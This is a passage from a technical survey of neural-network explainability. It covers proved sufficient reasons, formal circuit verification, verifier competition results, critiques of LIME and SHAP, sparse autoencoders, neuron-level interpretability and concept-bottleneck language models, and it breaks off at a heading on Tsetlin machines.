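With n features, this takes n queries. One pass is enough because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when more features are fixed, so a feature that was necessary when many others were fixed is still necessary when fewer are. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the program can keep that feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient, though it may contain unnecessary features.

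The order in which the program frees features can change the size of the explanation it finds. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 if 2A + B + C ≥ 2, and all three inputs are 1. If the program frees A first, B and C still add up to 2, so A stays free, and the program then has to keep both B and C. If it starts with B and C, it frees both and keeps only A. Neither result contains a redundant feature, so both are subset-minimal. Only the second is cardinally minimal, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features.

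### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

According to Bassan and colleagues, Barceló and colleagues worked out in 2020 how hard it is to find the smallest reason of each kind:

| | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |
| Smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

Finding a contrastive reason is easier for a decision tree than for a neural network, which has no list of leaves to search. For a tree, a program can check every leaf that gives a different answer and pick the one that requires changing the fewest features.

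Sufficient reasons are harder because they make a claim about all values of the free features. For a tree, a program can quickly check a proposed set by finding which leaves remain reachable, but there are 2ⁿ possible sets. For a neural network, even checking one set is a hard verification problem. The full question is whether there is a small set S such that, for every choice of values for the free features, the decision stays the same. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, such problems would have no fast general method even if a program could solve every NP problem instantly. For binary inputs, the question is no harder than reachability in a 1-safe Petri net.

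The one-at-a-time algorithm avoids the search over sets by finding only a subset-minimal reason. This takes polynomial time for a decision tree, but a neural network still requires n verification queries, each of which may be slow.

### When a proved reason is too strict

Bassan and colleagues note that sufficient reasons are commonly criticized for being so strict that they can become very large or uninformative. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of values of the other features, including combinations that never occur, such as images of random speckle. A global sufficient reason is stricter still because it must settle the decision for every input at once. It has to contain every feature that ever affects the decision, which for the three-input neuron means all three.

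Some proved reasons are short, but a short reason can be a bad sign, as the three-pixel reason for Shi and colleagues' digit network was. A network that recognizes digits well should need many fixed pixels, so a long reason can accurately describe a good network, but it is still hard to read.

One reply is to require the decision to stay the same only with a certain probability. If z comes from a distribution of inputs, S is a δ-sufficient reason when

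Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

Setting δ to 1 essentially gives back the strict definition. For the three-input neuron with A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, and with each free input equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probabilities are:

| Fixed features | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| A | 3/4 |
| A and B | 1/2 |
| A and C | 1 |

At δ = 0.75, A alone is a reason, shorter than the strict reason of A and C. But fixing B as well lowers the probability to 1/2, because B = 0 counts against the output. Since a probabilistic reason can stop being one when a feature is added, the one-pass algorithm's guarantee no longer holds. If it tries to free A, then C, then B, it frees only B and keeps A and C, although A alone is enough.

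Relaxing the definition to allow probabilistic reasons makes short reasons harder to find. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Arenas and colleagues that finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard for decision trees, whereas finding a strict one takes polynomial time.

Bassan and colleagues show that averaging over inputs removes this difficulty. They require the probability above, averaged over inputs x, to be at least δ. For the three-input neuron, the average is 0.5 with no features fixed, 0.625 with one, 0.75 with two and 1 with all three. They prove that fixing another feature never lowers this average, whatever the model, so one pass of the algorithm is again enough.

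If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the calculation takes polynomial time, even for a neural network. The program runs the network once on each row and compares the rows that have the same values on S, so it doesn't need a verifier. For a single input, the same problem remains NP-hard for neural networks. A program can also approximate the smallest reasons to within a constant factor in the averaged version, but not to within any bounded factor for a single input.

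However, the averaged version identifies features that usually determine the network's decisions on the dataset, whereas a rejected loan applicant wants to know about one decision. The average also proves nothing about inputs outside the dataset. With many features, few rows may agree on S. For example, 16 well-chosen black-or-white pixels could in principle distinguish 60,000 images. Each image would then agree only with itself, so those pixels would score a perfect 1 whatever the network had learned.

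### Proofs about internal components

Sufficient reasons consist of input features and don't describe the inside of the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same approach to circuits. A circuit here is a set of the network's components that reproduces its output while the remaining components hold substitute values. The components can be neurons or, in an image network, filters, each of which detects one small pattern anywhere in the image.

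Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that it works for every input in a continuous region, such as all images in which no pixel differs from a given image by more than ε. If f is the full network's output and f_C the circuit's, the requirement is

| f_C(z) − f(z) | ≤ δ for every z in the region

Verifiers normally analyse one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine two copies of the network into a single network. Both copies receive the same input. The first is intact, and in the second every component outside the circuit outputs a constant, usually zero. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is input-robust.

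Zero is an arbitrary choice, because a component may never output zero on real images. A different guarantee, patching robustness, covers every set of values that the components outside the circuit can take when the network receives inputs from a region. The intact copy receives any input from that region and passes the values of those components to the second copy, which runs the circuit on the original image. With a third copy, the verifier can prove both guarantees together.

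A circuit that contains the whole network is always faithful but explains nothing, so the circuit should also be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two binary inputs and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network combines all six components with exclusive or (⊕). The duplicates cancel, so its output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if combining only its own components also gives x₂.

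| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why testing single removals is not enough. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, but removing both leaves v₁, which is correct by itself. Hadad and colleagues use the circuit v₁ to v₅ for the weakest grade. Removing any one of the five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal, and the table uses the whole network instead.

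On this network, the one-at-a-time algorithm stops with five components when one would do, whatever order it tries them in. It can remove v₆, but then removing any other single component breaks the circuit. This happens because, as with probabilistic reasons, adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. For example, v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit satisfying both guarantees at once still satisfies them after components are added, provided two conditions hold. First, the region that supplies the outside values must include the region of inputs. Second, activations that the network can produce on separate inputs must also be possible together on a single input. Under these conditions, the algorithm ends with a subset-minimal circuit. The second condition is demanding, and even the six-weight exclusive-or network fails it,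 because each of its hidden neurons can output −1 but they never do so for the same input.

Under the same conditions, a slower search can find the smallest circuit. It collects small groups of components that break the network's output when removed together. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, just as every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason. The size of the smallest set that meets this requirement is therefore a lower limit on the size of any such circuit. On the digit network, the one-at-a-time algorithm sometimes found a circuit of this size.

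### What the proofs cost and gain

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four small vision networks, which have between about 10,000 and 270,000 parameters. For each circuit they took three images, usually of the same class, and removed components one at a time from the last layer to the first. One version checked each removal only on the three images. The other used α,β-CROWN to prove that the removal was safe for all nearby images. They then tested both kinds of circuit for input robustness:

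| Network | Components | Kept by sampling | Sampled circuits that passed | Kept by proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

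The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34. The proved circuits all passed, which was guaranteed because the method makes only removals it can prove safe. On every network, over half of the sampled circuits failed, although they had matched the full network on the images used to find them. Sampling took less than a third of a second on average. The pass rates exclude the 1% to 5% of checks in which the verifier ran out of time.

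On these settings, proved circuits need only one to three more components than sampled ones. The difference grows when the requirement is stronger. For the digit network, the results in the table allow for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. At 0.05, the proved circuits kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average. The difference also depends on how agreement is measured. In the table, the scores for the correct digit need only be within 2 of each other, which does not ensure that the circuit picks the same digit as the full network. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, the proved circuits had 12.0 neurons and the sampled ones 5.2, and 73% of the sampled circuits met the requirement.

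Patching robustness gave mixed results. For digits, the proved circuits had 17.0 neurons, against 20.0 for circuits found by setting the other neurons to zero, and only 58% of the zero-based circuits passed the robustness check. For the CIFAR-10 network, the proved circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each. A circuit that keeps nine tenths of the network explains little, though the tolerance was also much stricter, at 0.1 instead of 2. The verifier failed to finish 31% of the checks on the CIFAR-10 circuits found by the simpler methods.

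A proof about a circuit shows which components are enough near certain images, but not what they do. Hadad and colleagues examined one photograph of a bird in which an adversarial change was concentrated in the lower part of the image. A filter found only in the proved circuit responded strongly to that part, while the three filters found in both circuits did not. The researchers suggest that the extra filter may stabilise the circuit there, but this interpretation rests on one example, and the proof does not cover it.

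### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which give a good picture of what is currently possible. α,β-CROWN again came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

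These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Binary traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG16 image network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |

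The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network in the table, but left 77 unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the input region, and some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers are also harder because they multiply activations together and use more complicated functions than ReLU. The competition's transformers are still far smaller than the smallest current language models that people use for general tasks, which have hundreds of millions of parameters.

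The traffic-sign networks are the closest to the binary networks that researchers have turned into Petri nets, and no tool proved any property of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, so those cannot be proved, and the other nine remain open. These results come from general-purpose verifiers, most of which target ReLU networks, so solvers specialised in binary networks might do better.

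Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple to see how far approximate methods get. It searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with bounds, without splitting any neurons. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. It proved none on the CIFAR-100 networks, but that comparison is unfair because the designers had removed the problems that a basic bounding method could solve.

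Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, which usually lowers their accuracy. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It finished all but 5% of them. One of the CIFAR-10 networks classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any small change to the image. When the allowed change was four times as large, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could guarantee 35.5%.

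Computing an explanation is harder than solving a competition problem. Each competition problem is a single query, whereas a sufficient reason for a CIFAR-100 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels takes 1,024 queries, one per pixel. At the competition's limit of 100 seconds per query, that could take 28 hours. Each query is also harder, because a strict sufficient reason lets the free pixels take any value, while the competition's image problems mostly allow only slight changes in brightness. The wider range makes the bounds much looser. Limiting the free pixels to slight changes would make the queries easier, but the explanation would then hold only for images that look almost the same as the original.

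A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples from that set, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

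## Comparison with post-hoc attribution and circuit methods

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, require only running the network on chosen inputs, whereas a proof about the network requires its weights, a solver and sometimes hours of computing time. Both methods give each input feature a number meant to measure its importance for one prediction. Tarraf and colleagues dismiss them as approximations driven by correlation, and offer the Petri net as a way to find causes. The exclusive-or network is small enough to work through both methods by hand and show what they miss.

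### LIME and SHAP on exclusive or

LIME, introduced in 2016, makes altered copies of an input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the results. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation.

For the input (−1, +1), the network predicts +1. There are only four possible inputs, so LIME can use them all. If all four count equally, the best fit is

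prediction ≈ 0 + 0x₁ + 0x₂

Whatever the value of x₁, the network outputs +1 for one value of x₂ and −1 for the other, so a straight line can't capture the effect of either feature. A user might conclude that neither feature matters, although changing either one flips the prediction.

LIME normally gives closer copies more influence. Suppose each changed feature halves a copy's influence. The best fit becomes

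prediction ≈ −1/9 − x₁/3 + x₂/3

This has the right sign for three of the four inputs, but it gives −7/9 when both features change, where the network outputs +1. The user chooses how quickly influence falls with distance, and in this example that choice determines whether the features seem to matter.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the definition:

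φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. The value v(S) is the network's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when feature i is revealed.

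With every input equally likely, the network's average output is 0. It is still 0 after revealing only x₁ or only x₂, and it is 1 after revealing both. So

φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5

and φ₂ is the same by symmetry. These values are exact, and they come from running the network on all its inputs, so the objection about approximation and correlation doesn't apply here. A better objection is that they leave out how the features combine. The formula (x₂ − x₁)/2 also gives 1 at this input, with Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5, but its output becomes −1 if both features change.

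The other explanations of the same decision look quite different:

| Explanation of +1 at (−1, +1) | Result | What a person can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all inputs counting equally | 0 and 0 | The slope of the best straight-line fit |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | How far each feature moves the average output |
| Sufficient reason | x₁ and x₂ together | Which values are enough to fix the decision |
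| Contrastive reasons | x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | Which changes can reverse the decision |
| Trace, compared with (−1, −1) | Neuron 2's activation flips | Where in the network a change takes effect |

All five are correct as defined. The LIME result is wrong only if someone takes a zero slope to mean that a feature has no effect. Only the trace describes anything inside the network, and unlike the Shapley values, it does not depend on which inputs are common in practice.

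### What replaces a missing feature

A network can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to fill the gap with some value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common ways: copy the value from a reference input, draw it from the data at random, or draw it from those cases in the data that match the known features. At (−1, +1), the choice of reference input alone can change everything:

| Source of the missing values | φ₁ | φ₂ |
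|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The input (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| The input (+1, +1) | 2 | 0 |
| The input (+1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

With (−1, −1) as the reference, x₂ gets all the credit. Chan and colleagues used the same pair of inputs for their traces, and the result is one-sided for the same reason.

When features are correlated, drawing values at random can give different scores from drawing them from matching cases. Suppose a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data. For the input (+1, +1), random draws give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Matching draws give each feature 0.5, even though the network ignores x₂, because knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁.

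*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends random draws for debugging a model and matching draws for finding which features predict its output in real data. Random draws can create impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, so some researchers reject them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of human readers, analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that treats every missing feature as independent, although it produces the most unrealistic inputs.

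Neither choice makes rankings stable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in that case. In one experiment, two features had a correlation of 0.9 and nearly equal effects. Their order flipped between trained models at a rate of 0.48 for one version of SHAP and 0.34 for another, compared with 0.5 for a random order.

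### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who work on proved reasons have sharply criticized SHAP. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. They look for decisions where Shapley values disagree with relevance, and they use exact values to rule out the approximations in SHAP software as the cause.

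Their main example has four features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), it outputs 0. The first feature is irrelevant to this output, because the model outputs 0 whenever the other three features are 0. Yet the first feature's Shapley value is 0.1719, larger in absolute value than the −0.1198 of each relevant feature.

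The number arises because, when nothing else is known, learning that the first feature is 0 raises the chance of an output of 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. This is true of the model on average but does not help explain why this particular output was 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. They report the share of functions with at least one affected decision. Each function makes 16 decisions, so the share of decisions, calculated here from their counts, is lower:

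| Problem | Functions affected | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The most common problem, a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature, is arguably not a mistake. The three-input neuron from earlier outputs 1 when at least two of "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0" hold. For A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, the Shapley values are 1/3, −1/6 and 1/3. B is irrelevant because A and C already guarantee an output of 1, but its negative score correctly reflects that B = 0 counts against that output. The wrong rankings in a tenth of decisions are harder to excuse, because people mostly use SHAP to rank features.

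Shapley values can also assign zero to the only feature that matters. In one example from Létoffé and colleagues, a model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs −1/2 or 3/2, depending on x₂. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25. *The Explanation Game* (2025) shows how to construct such cases by choosing outputs in a part of the input space that is irrelevant to the decision, which shifts the averages as desired. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't jump, so the failures don't depend on Boolean functions or abrupt branches.

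Defenders of SHAP have mostly pointed to its record. In a passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote, they acknowledge its limitations but cite discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour. They are right, but a method can still be useful for finding candidates to test by experiment. A stronger defence is that a Shapley value measures a feature's average effect, not whether features are sufficient for a prediction. This defence works only if users understand the difference, since an applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan isn't asking about averages over other people's incomes.

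### Repaired scores

The critics don't want to abandon Shapley values altogether. They keep the formula and replace the average output v(S) with a test:

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise

A feature then scores above zero exactly when it is relevant. In the four-feature example, the first feature gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. In the example with a misleading zero, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For exclusive or, the scores stay at 0.5 each. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) was an early proposal of this kind. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) connects the repaired scores with indices of voting power, which measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

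After the repair, B scores 0 for the three-input neuron, so its score no longer shows that it counts against the output. Computing the scores also requires checking every set S for sufficiency, which can be slow. For complex models, the tool nuSHAP therefore tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. It takes 49 seconds for an MNIST digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, but it can label a set of pixels sufficient merely because no other image in the sample has the same values for those pixels.

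Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features in the two tools' rankings, scoring them from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). The average was 0.0 for MNIST and 0.84 for the iris flower data. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the small datasets, although some overlap is inevitable for iris, which has only four features. The comparison shows that the choice of score matters a great deal for images, but it can't show which ranking is better because the sampling weakens nuSHAP's guarantee.

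Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the formula covers every set of features. Compiling the network first can reduce the work. In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León trained a binary network with 13 inputs and 13 hidden neurons to classify housing blocks as high or low in value, then compiled it into a type of circuit that makes counting easy. The circuit gave the same scores as the network and did so far faster. A compiled network can therefore provide both attributions and proved reasons, but the limits on compilation still apply.

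### Reading activations in large models

LIME and SHAP, as used above, do not examine the network's internals. Researchers who study the internals of large language models rarely attempt an exact encoding. They try to translate activations into concepts a person can recognise, and accept some error so that their methods scale to large models.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to perform this translation. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, write its result as

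x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + error

where x is a vector of activations. Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature (here a part of the network's internal state, not of its input), and each f is a number saying how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the f values at zero. A researcher then reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and gives it a name. By 2024, according to *i am the golden gate bridge*, a discussion of Anthropic's results, this had located millions of concepts in the language model Claude Sonnet. The largest published size estimates for a Petri net concern networks with about 235,000 weights.

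An attribution graph connects such features. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input, so they can replace the layer. For a single prompt, the graph contains the active features, with arrows showing how much each contributed to later ones. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes replacing the parts of GPT-2 in this way, including the part that determines which earlier words to attend to. Each token activates only about 10 to 20 of the features that determine attention. An attribution graph closely resembles a formal trace, but its steps have meaningful names and its values only approximate the network's.

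The approximation is one limit on faithfulness. Friedman and colleagues point out another, which is that earlier graphs took the attention pattern as given, so they could explain what happened after the model attended to a word but not why it attended to that word.

Feature names are also a weak point. Friedman and colleagues consider reading example texts subjective, and looked for explicit rules in GPT-2 small instead. One rule raises the likelihood of "English" after a Canadian city followed by "speaks", while another suppresses it if the city is Montreal. Examples where a feature is active won't reveal the second kind of rule, because it keeps the feature inactive. About 100 rules described most features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. The test was also easy, since it compared each feature's strongest activations with cases where the feature was completely inactive.

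Activation patching, which Yavuz used, avoids the approximate copy by replacing activations in the real network with ones from another run. The intervention is exact, but the conclusion depends on the replacement value. A result on a few prompts also may not hold for others, just as many of the sampled circuits that Hadad and colleagues tested failed on nearby images.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a more basic problem with treating directions as concepts. Adding one particular vector to a language model's activations made the model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly the vector was added. In another experiment, two vectors each produced a different task, and their sum produced an unrelated one. Exclusive or behaves similarly, since changing either input flips the answer and changing both restores it. A label for a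 direction is therefore reliable only for the strengths and combinations that someone has tested.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to decompose its models completely into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now puts more effort into monitoring models and investigating specific incidents. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the urgency of this work, so it isn't proof that full decomposition is impossible. These investigations often need only one fact about a model's internal state rather than a complete account.

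### Whether a neuron means anything

A trace that names hidden neuron 212 helps a reader only if that neuron responds to something a person can recognise.

For several years, most researchers believed that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used sparse autoencoders for that reason.

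In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples. Ordinary improvements to the architecture of that older image model made its least readable layer almost entirely readable, with no change in size or training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, while 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

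On this view, much of the apparent mixture is a single concept that expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated. But whether they count as one job depends on how one defines a job, and Cammarata says the 90% figure changes with that definition and with how weak an activation one includes. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis and its audits as preliminary.

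*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, has firmer measurements. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a 35-billion-parameter model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions capture a lot but not everything. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

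Anthropic's own researchers have also turned to studying neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to a model's output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the word "John", which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, similarly found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly through them.

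In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that in practical tests, individual neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether descriptions based on existing text will help predict new behaviour in unfamiliar situations, one of the field's original aims.

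A trace of a model's neurons can also be too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their error may rise by 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a trace with 286,000 entries for a single token would need another round of selection or summary, which could introduce its own errors.

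These results may not transfer to the binary networks that researchers have encoded as Petri nets. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is extreme, in roughly the top or bottom 3% of its range. A binary neuron has no weak activations, since it always outputs −1 or +1. The hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network happen to be perfectly readable, since each singles out one input, but researchers would have to check whether this holds for a large binary network.

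### Faithfulness, coverage, cost and readability

The methods fail in different places:

| Method | Faithfulness | Coverage | Cost | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri net trace | Exact at every step | One input | Low for one run | Every operation, without meanings |
| Proved reasons | Exact for the output | All inputs that share the fixed values | Many solver queries | Good if the reason is short |
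| LIME and SHAP | Depends on the reference inputs | One input, compared with others | Seconds to minutes in most tests | One number per feature |
| Autoencoders and attribution graphs | Approximate | One prompt per graph | Extra training, but works on large models | Named concepts, partly subjective |
| Neuron descriptions | Exact activations, approximate meanings | The texts examined | Automated, and works on large models | Good for one neuron, poor for thousands |

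There is little reason to use LIME or SHAP on a small network with few features, because a solver can find the sufficient and contrastive reasons and a compiled circuit can supply exact Shapley values. The exact methods don't scale to language models, so researchers have to work with approximate meanings and test them by intervention.

The most promising combination is to attach neuron descriptions to formal traces, so that each exact activation comes with a meaning. In a small binary network, these descriptions could also be exact if they came from a decision diagram compiled for each neuron. In a larger network, the descriptions would come from sampled inputs, and a proof that a neuron caused a decision would not show whether its description was right.

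## Comparison with models that are interpretable by design

All the methods so far explain an already trained network. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should instead train a model that people can read. Such a model is its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether a second model agrees with it. If a separate explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users usually can't tell which cases those are. The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough to use.

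### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from structured data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. Rudin writes that complex models often do no better than simple ones on such data when it is well prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models, correcting the data errors this exposed, and retraining. Its most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

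COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries have at least one, compared with 2% of forms with two entries. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, an omission they could see at once in a list of three rules.

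The COMPAS comparison shows only that three rules match one commercial product, and both may predict poorly. But Rudin claims only that accuracy and readability need not conflict, and that she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that requires a black box. For images, she accepts that deep learning is far more accurate than older methods and that readability is harder to define, since a single pixel means nothing.

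### Named concepts in image and language models

A concept bottleneck model is designed to supply the missing meanings. It first predicts concepts that people recognise, such as "has wings", and then computes its answer from them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because the list of concepts omits useful information. The bottleneck can also leak, in that the number for "has wings" might also carry information about the background. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), models that bypass their concepts in this way can be accurate while giving unfaithful explanations. That paper proposes captioning each image and training a separate classifier that receives only the caption.

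The largest test on language comes from a company, Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They labelled its training text with about 33,000 concepts and inserted a concept layer between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible token. The score is then an exact sum:

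score = part from named concepts + part from unnamed concepts + remainder

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that a language model can have a concept layer and still perform well. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that the layer does not reduce performance more as models get larger. That conclusion is less certain because the concept library makes up most of the smallest models, which exaggerates how quickly the models improve with size.

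The concept layer also explains less than the exact sum suggests. On average, 88% of the score's magnitude comes from concepts, but this figure includes unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The transformer before the layer is an ordinary one, so a user can learn which concepts raised a word's score, but not how the network detected them.

The remainder may also compensate when someone switches a concept off, leaving the answer unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares four small concept-based language models and proposes a design in which changing a concept has the same effect on the full model's prediction as on the readable part.

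### A Tsetlin machine learns exclusive or

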